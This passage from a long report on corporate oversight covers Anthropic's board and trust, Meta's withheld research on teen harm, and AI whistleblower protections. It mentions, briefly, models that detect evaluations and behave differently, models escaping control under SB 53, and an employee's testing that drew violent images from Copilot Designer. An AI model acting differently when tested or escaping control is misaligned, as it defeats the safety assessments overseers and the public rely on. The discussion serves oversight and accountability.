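Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed one. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a stopping power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They would ask OpenAI to publish how many release decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result, which would not reveal how to build a model.

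### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion at the start of trading when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026). At that value, a 2% stake would be worth about $40 billion, but the $2 million alternative allows much smaller shareholders to sue over the company's public purpose.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that it filed with the US securities regulator before the listing, splits control between its founders and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company run the trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the seven board seats work:

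| Seats | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the seven founders hold a majority of votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must agree |

The trust therefore needs the last seat for a majority, and HeadTopics says the founders are likely to control the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic is exempt because the trust's own power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, so the trust's power has helped the founders gain a say over the seat that decides the trust's majority.

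NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive and can act only by electing and removing directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and sees it as a competent governance body but not an AI safety body. This may be reasonable, since trustees who meet occasionally should perhaps pick good directors and leave technical questions to them. But the directors then need good information.

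Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Drug companies have long experience of reporting harm from their products, but a drug can't detect a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic's draft filing warned that the company's models may do this. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the filing called models' possible awareness of evaluations a significant limit on the company's ability to assess safety. It also said that new abilities may go unnoticed until after release.

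Companies put such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. In an oversight case, the warnings could instead help the plaintiff, because directors who have signed a document calling their main safety sensor unreliable can't easily claim that nobody told them. The plaintiff would then ask what other feedback the directors had arranged.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides for some safety reporting to the board. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, a secondary source, says that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, after which the board and trust receive it with the reviewers' feedback. Directors can then compare that feedback with management's conclusion. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for documenting a senior executive in charge of risk,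 while the median company scored zero. But because the report arrives after the chief executive has approved it, directors may learn of management's decision too late to object.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little influence on any of this. They have one vote per share, but the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including shareholders' proposals. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column, goes further and says ordinary shareholders will have "zero voice". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that activist shareholders raised child safety at Meta's annual meetings for years while the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about child safety. Founder control can protect Anthropic from investors who care only about profit, but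 it would also let the founders ignore investors who notice a danger.

### A reporting system for a board

A board could turn the lessons of these cases into a short set of rules. The following example is for an invented AI developer. Its board has a three-member safety committee, whose secretary works for the committee and not for management. The deadlines run from the moment an employee first notices the event, even if nobody has confirmed it.

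| Event | Who reports it | Deadline | What the committee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a system outside its test environment | Head of security | 24 hours | Decides within two days whether to pause the work |
| A test result crosses a limit in the safety framework | Leader of the test team | Two working days | Checks that the required safeguards are in place |
| A tester or safety employee objects in writing to a release | The person objecting, directly to the secretary | Before the vote | Replies in writing |
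| An executive wants to waive a safety requirement | That executive | Before the waiver starts | Approves or refuses |
| Staff found no reportable event | Head of safety | Every month | Checks what staff looked for and how |

A board could demand a signed statement before a vote. Under the last row, it would also receive one in months without a vote, so that directors can tell a month with nothing to report from a month when the reporting channel failed.

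In the earlier example of late feedback, a product manager held a hazard report for ten days when the vote was nine days away. Under these rules, the leader of the test team must send the report within two working days, marked "unconfirmed". Even with a weekend in between, the committee has five days to question the testers. If the committee can't reach a view by then, the vote is postponed.

The rule that a release waits for the report matters more than any deadline. Before each vote, the secretary confirms that every required report has arrived and that the committee has answered each written objection. If a report or an answer is missing, the chair cannot put the release on the agenda. The committee must give a reason for its answer but need not agree with the objection, so a single employee can't block a product indefinitely. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that the pay and promotion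 of the person who challenges a decision should not depend on whether that decision is approved. The committee could therefore set the head of safety's pay and approve any dismissal.

The minutes should list the reports directors received, the questions they asked, the decision and the reason for overriding any objection. Lawyers may prefer shorter minutes, but directors who took a warning seriously and made a defensible mistake will want a record of it, and since the 2025 amendments the minutes may be most of what a court sees. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against adding objections to the record afterwards, because this makes it look as though directors considered dissent they never heard in time. Filing a dated copy of each objection with the secretary would prevent this.

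### Too many reports

Directors could receive so much of this material that they miss what matters. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Boeing's second case suggests a similar danger for boards, because regular reports helped protect the directors in court. Companies therefore have a legal reason to send their boards many reports, whether or not anyone can find the important ones.

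Suppose that a developer logs 400 safety reports a quarter and that four of them call for a board decision. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 67 hours. A committee with six hours could read 36, and if it picked them at random, it would have a 9% chance of seeing any given important report. If staff instead forward the 20 they judge most serious, and catch nine in ten of the important ones, the committee needs just over three hours and sees 3.6 of the four on average. The committee therefore needs staff to sort the reports, but this lets the people whom the board oversees choose what it sees.

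The committee can check the sorting by having its own adviser read a random 30 of the 380 reports that staff held back. If managers had wrongly held back 20 reports, the adviser would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If they had wrongly held back only one, the chance would be 8%. Sampling can reveal repeated suppression but will usually miss a single suppressed warning, so the committee also needs the direct line from safety staff.

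## Internal research on harm withheld by social media companies

A board's adviser can sample the reports that managers withhold only if those reports were written. When a company studies whether its own product harms people, managers and lawyers can intervene much earlier. They can decide against a study, stop it, soften its wording, claim it is confidential legal material, or leave it out of their response to a legislature.

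Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case because a leak, former employees and years of lawsuits have exposed internal documents. AI recommender systems rank the posts in its feeds by predicting what each user will respond to. Meta's research on teenagers was therefore partly research on how an AI system affects its users.

### The Facebook Files

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series about internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left Facebook (now Meta). Haugen also sent documents to the US securities regulator and Congress, and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October.

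The article on Instagram and teenagers described focus groups, diary studies and surveys from 2019 onwards. One 2019 project combined conversations with about 40 teenagers and a survey of about 2,500 in the United States and Britain. Another surveyed more than 22,000 users in six countries. By 2021 researchers were surveying tens of thousands of people and comparing their answers with records of what they had seen on Instagram.

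In the most quoted result, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. A slide said Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls, which was too broad because the figure covered only girls who already had such feelings. Facebook replied that the Journal had misread the research. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Even on body image, most said it helped or made no difference.

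The Journal and Facebook also used different denominators for suicidal thoughts. The Journal reported that, among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook answered that this was about 1% of all the teenagers in the survey. Both calculations can be right, but even 1% of ten million teenagers would be 100,000 people.

Facebook's better objection was that the surveys recorded what teenagers believed about the causes of their feelings. Teenagers may blame an app for feelings caused by a bad month at school, or fail to notice how the app affects them. A survey without a comparison group can't show whether the app caused the feelings, so the objection is a reason to run an experiment.

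The leak did change one decision. Facebook had been developing a version of Instagram for children under 13 and continued after attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories asked it to stop. It paused the project within two weeks of the Journal's article.

### What Meta told Congress

In March 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House committee that the research he had seen showed mental health benefits from using social apps to connect with others. That August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked him for the company's research on young users. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that did not include the studies. It wrote that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much, and that it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion.

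The statement about consensus was defensible, but the senators had asked what Facebook itself had found. The argument for confidentiality is stronger. Researchers write more bluntly when they don't expect outsiders to read their slides, and the "one in three" headline was the kind of shorthand that looks terrible in a newspaper. But congressional committees can receive documents in confidence, so the need for candor does not explain why the senators got none of the research. Without the leak a few weeks later, they would have had only the letter.

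### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, an experiment that asked selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week. According to court filings that Insurance Journal (2025) describes, those who stopped using it reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings, from American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies, allege that Meta neither published the result nor continued the research.

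The two sides disagree about why the study ended. TechSpot reports that Meta blamed its result on negative press about social media in internal correspondence. Meta's spokesman later said that the company stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

The criticism of the method is reasonable. Quitting an app has no placebo, so participants in a deactivation study know that they have left Facebook. Those who have read for months that Facebook is bad for people may report feeling better because they expected to. But the researchers could have reduced the problem by extending the study, or by asking participants beforehand what they expected and checking whether this explained the result. If the method was the only problem, it is odd that the company ended the research as well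 as the study.

Outside evidence suggests that Mercury's result was probably in the right direction. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American users to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Their 2020 paper reported a small improvement in well-being, about 0.09 standard deviations. Meta later cooperated with academics on a larger deactivation experiment around the 2020 election, with some 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. That experiment also found small improvements in how people felt. Meta's participation suggests that it was not trying to withhold every unwelcome result, although the academics' paper on this question did not appear until 2025.

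Mercury would therefore have shown an overseer that Facebook had some causal evidence of harm when it was telling politicians how little anyone knew, though it would not have proved that Facebook was dangerous. Particle.news' *Unsealed Filings Allege Meta Halted Study Showing Mental-Health Gains*, an automated summary of press reports, reports the plaintiffs' claim that Meta later told lawmakers it could not quantify harm to teenagers. Meta could answer that nobody can quantify harm to teenagers from a flawed study of Facebook users. An accurate answer to Congress would still have mentioned the study and its flaws, so that the committee could decide whether to ask for a better one.

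### Arturo Béjar's survey

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's engineering work on user safety until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019. In 2021 Instagram's researchers asked more than 200,000 users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Among users under 16, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, 26% had seen hostility towards people because of characteristics such as race or religion, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at others' posts.

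Béjar emailed results from the survey to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. He argued that the company's usual statistics missed most of what users went through. He says Zuckerberg never replied. The findings became public in November 2023, when Béjar spoke to the Wall Street Journal and then to a Senate subcommittee.

Meta's usual statistic was prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. It can be tiny even when bad experiences are common. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.05% of views are of bullying and that a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. If each view is independent, the chance of seeing at least one bullying post in a week is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. In practice the posts cluster, so fewer teenagers see any and some see many. Prevalence also leaves out anything that hurts users without breaking a rule, such as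 most posts that make girls compare their bodies with other people's.

Meta replied to Béjar that surveys of users' perceptions and counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things. This is true, so an overseer needs both. Meta regularly published prevalence but did not publish the survey, so readers of its public reports would have learned how well it enforced its rules but very little about how often teenagers had bad experiences.

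### Lawyers' influence on research

After Haugen's leak, lawyers scrutinized Meta's research more closely. In September 2025, the Washington Post and a Senate subcommittee heard from current and former employees who had studied virtual reality (VR) at the company. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that Meta's lawyers had screened, altered and sometimes blocked research on children's safety. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. He said a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their notes.

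Meta called the account a false narrative drawn from selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its VR and related products since the start of 2022. It attributed the deletion to privacy laws, which require companies to remove data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. This could explain why the recording was deleted, but not why researchers could not keep an anonymous note that a child had encountered a predator.

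Lawyers can also limit who can read research by bringing it under attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The privilege doesn't cover facts, so if a survey finds that 13% of young users received sexual advances, sending the survey to a lawyer doesn't make that number privileged. But if lawyers commission the research, or if researchers discuss the findings only in messages that also discuss legal advice, the company's opponents may have to go to court to get the findings.

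This happened in the District of Columbia, whose attorney general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users. Meta handed over four documents during the case and then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately before ruling, and D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* gives her reasoning. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits, and in them researchers pass on what lawyers had told them:

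- In two documents, the lawyers advised removing parts of research that showed Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
- Another describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits.
- The last concerns a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which the researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives.

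The planned presentation matters most for oversight inside the company, because executives could have used it to change the product. It was not meant for judges or legislators. If lawyers weaken such a presentation, the people with the power to act also lose information, and they may sincerely tell a board or a senator that they have seen no cause for concern.

To keep the documents, the District argued that Meta had described them too poorly when it claimed privilege, that Meta had waived privilege by publicly denying that it buried research, and that the crime-fraud exception applied. Williams rejected the first two arguments and accepted the third. Under the exception, privilege does not protect advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. The District needed to show only probable cause, and Williams stressed that she was not deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong.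 Meta did not dispute that the researchers' messages were genuine. In its reply, quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, the company said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, which does not rule out advice to leave something out of a study.

Other judges may not follow Williams. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. The District's appeal court let Williams's ruling stand in July 2026, but only because it was not a "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. The appeal court did not have to find that Williams was right. A company's lawyers therefore can't be certain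 whether a court will later protect their advice about research, but they probably give some of it anyway.

### How long the findings took to surface

The table gives the time between each piece of research, or advice about research, and its first public appearance. It gives a range where only the year is known.

| Material | Date | Became public | How | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys on Instagram and teenagers | October–November 2019 | September 2021 | Haugen's leak | 22–23 months |
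| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | Unsealed court filings | 59–70 months |
| Béjar's email on bad experiences | October 2021 | November 2023 | Béjar himself | 25 months |
| Lawyers' advice to researchers | November 2022–July 2023 | October 2025 | Court ruling | 27–35 months |
| VR interview in Germany | 2023 | September 2025 | Former employees | 21–32 months |

All five lags are long compared with the time between Meta's product changes, and all five ended because of a person or a court that Meta did not control. The lags probably understate the delay, since the table can't include studies that are still hidden. The table also leaves out research that Meta published willingly, so it doesn't show how the company treats an average study.

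The figures give little indication of how long an overseer waited for a remedy. A New Mexico court ordered Meta to change its products for teenagers in August 2026, nearly seven years after the 2019 surveys. By then, a girl who was 13 during the surveys was 19 or 20.

### The trials of 2026

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 for misleading users about safety. On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a jury found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The penalty was $375 million. Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026) says that the jury awarded the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations, and that the state had asked for about $2.1 billion.

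Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Such claims traditionally cover things like polluted waterways, and Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right. Biedscheid disagreed and compared the platforms' effects to pollution that spreads beyond a factory. In August he ordered the company to pay $567 million and accept limits on teenagers' use (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The two awards total $942 million. Meta said it would appeal, and the attorney general expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" (KANW, 2026, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*).

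The order has little effect on Meta's recommender system. Biedscheid said that free speech law and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm or to features such as endless scrolling. He did order Meta to prevent its chatbots from holding "romantic or sensual" conversations with children in New Mexico. Reuters had reported in 2025, citing internal documents, that the chatbots could hold such conversations. Hay and colleagues write that states have recently brought public nuisance claims over artificial intelligence as well.

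In Los Angeles, a woman who had used social media compulsively as a young child sued Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, over her depression and anxiety. On 25 March a jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). One of the woman's claims was failure to warn of the risks, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Such a claim depends heavily on what a company knew and when, so internal research is especially valuable to the person suing.

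The largest case, which 29 states brought in federal court in 2023, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. It ended eight days later in a proposed settlement with most of the states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, if the court approves. Other accounts round the total to $18 billion. About $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). PPC Land (2026) cites New Jersey's figure of $12.1 billion as the minimum. Meta denied the states' allegations.

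The settlement would give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent could lift, and forbid Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor would have wide access to information and could take concerns to the attorneys general. The New Mexico order, by contrast, requires Meta to send written reports on its own compliance twice a year for five years, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Those reports could show that Meta has installed a time limit without showing whether teenagers are better off. The auditor in the larger settlement is supposed to assess how well the safety features work.

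Settlements limit what the public learns because they end trials. Zuckerberg was due to testify in Oakland, but the case settled before the jury heard him. The settlement with Meta's shareholders also spared him from testifying about Facebook's privacy breaches. Meta settled a Kentucky school district's claims before trial, and those of an 18-year-old woman shortly before a trial expected in November. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites Bloomberg's count of about 9,800 injury cases still pending in state and federal courts against the four largest social media companies. Florida rejected the states' deal and says it will go to trial. Some of these cases will probably bring out more documents, but a company can keep many of them from a wider audience by settling each case before trial.

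The states relied heavily on Meta's own research and internal communications, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation. The documents already public helped the states, but their use may discourage companies from doing such research in future.

### The incentive not to measure

Suppose that two companies make equally harmful apps, but only one pays researchers to look for harm. If both are sued, jurors may see the slides from that research as proof that the company knew about the harm, while the other company can say that the science was uncertain. Lawyers at other companies then have a reason to advise against such research.

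An example with invented figures shows how strong the effect could be. A study costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding serious harm. If it does, fixing the product saves the company $20 million, but the study's documents add $50 million to what the company expects to pay for past harm. The company's expected result, which excludes the benefit to users, is 0.3 × (20 − 50) − 1, a loss of $10 million, so a company that cares only about money won't run the study. It would run the study if the extra legal cost fell below about $17 million, or if it expected to pay more than $10 million for not investigating.

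Some evidence suggests that Meta's managers reasoned this way. The day after the Journal's Instagram article, Zuckerberg told colleagues in an email, which emerged in the New Mexico case, that he was considering whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple did not seem to study such things and drew less criticism. The four documents in the District of Columbia case also show lawyers trying to limit research because of litigation. The habit isn't limited to Meta. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which business groups filed in support of Meta, cites an article for in-house lawyers on how to avoid creating the "Internal Document from Hell".

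This evidence shows that executives and lawyers felt the pressure, but not that the amount of research fell. Meta was evidently still studying teenagers' mental health in 2022 and 2023, since the lawyers had studies to redesign. Its claim of nearly 180 approved VR studies also suggests that research continued, though the count doesn't show which questions researchers were allowed to ask. Nobody outside the company can count the studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

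New Mexico's jury penalised Meta for misleading the public. A company that had published its surveys early would have had a much better defence to that claim, though it might still have been sued over the harm itself. Ignorance is not a complete defence to negligence either, because a court can ask what a careful company would have found out. But a plaintiff without internal documents must prove this with outside experts, which is harder and more expensive than showing a jury the company's own slides. Companies therefore do have an incentive to avoid research, but it is smaller than the simple story of the two companies implies.

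### Duties to study and to share data

Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by requiring companies to study the harm their products may cause. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the serious risks their systems create, including risks to children and to mental health. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company would have to include any harm it knew about in its assessment, and would risk a fine for an inadequate assessment if it avoided finding out.

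The duty is hard to enforce because the company writes its own assessment and can choose a shallow method that finds little, just as Meta's prevalence figures captured few bad experiences. The Act therefore also lets outside researchers check the companies' work. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to apply for a platform's non-public data to study these risks. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens trade secrets or security. Also in October 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data, which the Act already required platforms to provide.

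The law gives outside researchers access to a platform's data but not its internal slides, so it would not have revealed Project Mercury. Access to the data might still have made the slides less important. With records of what teenagers saw and how long they stayed, outside researchers could run their own version of the 2021 surveys and publish the results without approval from Meta's lawyers.

Researchers can run some experiments without a platform's permission. Allcott and colleagues recruited Facebook users and paid them to stop using the site, and a regulator could fund the same study every year for each large app. Testing a different way of ranking Facebook posts is much harder without Meta's cooperation, because Meta controls what each user sees. A law requiring platforms to run such tests, designed by an outside team, would address the most important question about a recommender system,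 which is whether the ranking itself causes harm.

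## Employee warnings that go past management

Employees can often tell whether their company ran an experiment and dropped the result, which outside researchers can't learn by repeating the experiment. They see test results before anyone summarises them, and some see which paragraphs are cut before publication. An employee who takes this knowledge to a director, a regulator or a journalist provides information that no manager or lawyer has selected, as Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar did at Meta.

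How much an overseer can rely on such warnings depends on how many people know about a hazard and how willing each is to speak. Suppose ten employees know, and each has a 5% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the company's contracts frighten them enough to cut each person's chance to 1%, the chance of any warning falls below 10%. An overseer who initially put the risk of a hazard at 10% could lower that estimate to 6.2% after hearing nothing if each employee had a 5% chance of speaking, but only to 9.1% if each had a 1% chance. In practice the chances are not independent, because one warning may encourage others.

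In a hypothetical case, a contractor tests a model for a large developer in California, and the model gives expert help with making a biological weapon in 12 of 200 attempts. The developer's system card leaves the test out and calls the risk low. The contractor doesn't know whether somebody forgot the result, hid it or found a flaw in the test. To warn an overseer, the contractor needs a contract that permits the report, a recipient who can investigate it, and some protection against losing the job.

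### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, people who left OpenAI could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company publicly. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, describes the terms. The ban on criticism was permanent, and the agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed.

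Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise the company. He said that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and journalists valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 11 May he confirmed this in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum. Vox published an investigation on 17 May, and the next day Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company then dropped the non-criticism clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

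OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, about seven years before outsiders learned of them. The company withdrew the threat to equity a week after Kokotajlo's comment. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the equity provision, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

Anthropic had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements too. In July 2024 a co-founder said the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones.

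### The right-to-warn letter and the SEC complaint

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter on 4 June 2024. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), they asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested financial benefits.
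- To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- To support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request was the most demanding, though the signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go public, because ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts and many of the dangers that worried them involved none. The letter did not identify a particular model or test, so it gave regulators nothing specific to investigate. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April.

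In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company had made staff give up the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers and ask for its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). An SEC rule forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

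Unlike the open letter, the complaint gave an agency contracts to examine and a rule to check them against. Five senators wrote to Altman about it, but AIWI found no public sign that the SEC had acted. The whistleblowers also argued that OpenAI misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this approach would leave staff with nothing to report if their developer had made no commitments.

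The SEC may now be a less useful place for employees to take warnings. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, describes weaker enforcement of the rule against impeding whistleblowers and a steep fall in whistleblower awards, to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. But Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should give its staff stronger protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected shareholder fraud.

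### Shane Jones and the internal route

CNBC reported in March 2024 that Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had spent his own time testing Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that used OpenAI's technology. It produced violent and sexualised pictures, and images of teenagers with assault rifles. He raised the problem inside Microsoft in December 2023, and the company referred him to OpenAI. After hearing nothing, he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, but took it down when Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

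Jones wrote to US senators in January. On 6 March he sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and asked the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents. Within days of CNBC's story, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had used. The commission confirmed that it had his letter but would not comment.

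The visible response came after the news coverage, though Microsoft may already have been working on a fix. OpenAI disputed an earlier part of Jones's account, saying that a technique he had reported did not get around its safety systems. But Jones gave the board and the agency something their staff could check by typing in the same prompts.

Whistleblowers often raise their concerns internally first, as Jones did. The SEC's whistleblower office wrote in its 2017 report that almost 83% of the insiders who had received awards had first raised the matter internally or understood that their superiors already knew. Including those who understood that their superiors already knew raises the figure, and the count leaves out whistleblowers whose tips did not lead to a successful case. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official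 channel before approaching the press, but gives no numbers.

Neither source is about AI companies in particular, but Wilson and colleagues quote AI employees from an anonymous survey. One expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences", another thought that telling journalists might work best for urgent problems, and a third had not known that government channels existed. A few quotations aren't enough to tell how common these views are. If most people do try internal channels first, overseers usually hear from them only after those channels have failed.

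### What California protects

SB 53, the California law that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, also protects some whistleblowers on their staff. The relevant section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), protects a "covered employee". The definition in FindLaw's copy limits this term to people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

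These employees may report that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

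California's general labour law protects other employees who report a violation of any law, including SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this protection covers reports about a developer's misleading safety statements. Neither set of rules normally covers contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that legislators narrowed SB 53 in early September 2025, removing protections for contractors, board members and corporate officers. The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists, even if no harm has occurred yet, so the article's summary table is too broad in marking employees as unprotected before harm occurs. The table is right about smaller dangers. For example,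 an employee who foresees 20 deaths, with no law broken, has no protection under SB 53.

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and give each person who reports one monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This lets directors see warnings without relying on the managers who write their briefings, but it can be slow. If a warning arrives just after one quarterly summary, directors may not see it until the next, three months later. A developer can release a new model in less time than that, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

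The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. For example, if only six people saw a test result, the company could narrow the possible authors of a report that mentions it to those six.

A covered employee who sues a developer for retaliation must show that the warning probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can halt the retaliation while the case continues and award legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so any deterrent comes mainly from the employee's lawsuit.

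Outside the company, SB 53's protections cover reports to the attorney general and federal authorities. They don't explicitly cover going to the press, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The attorney general has no clear power to intervene if no law has been broken, so a covered employee could make a well-founded, protected report and see nothing happen.

### European rules and the federal bill

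Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and subcontractors' staff who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, which must normally give feedback within three months. They can also go public if the authority takes no appropriate action or if the public is in imminent danger.

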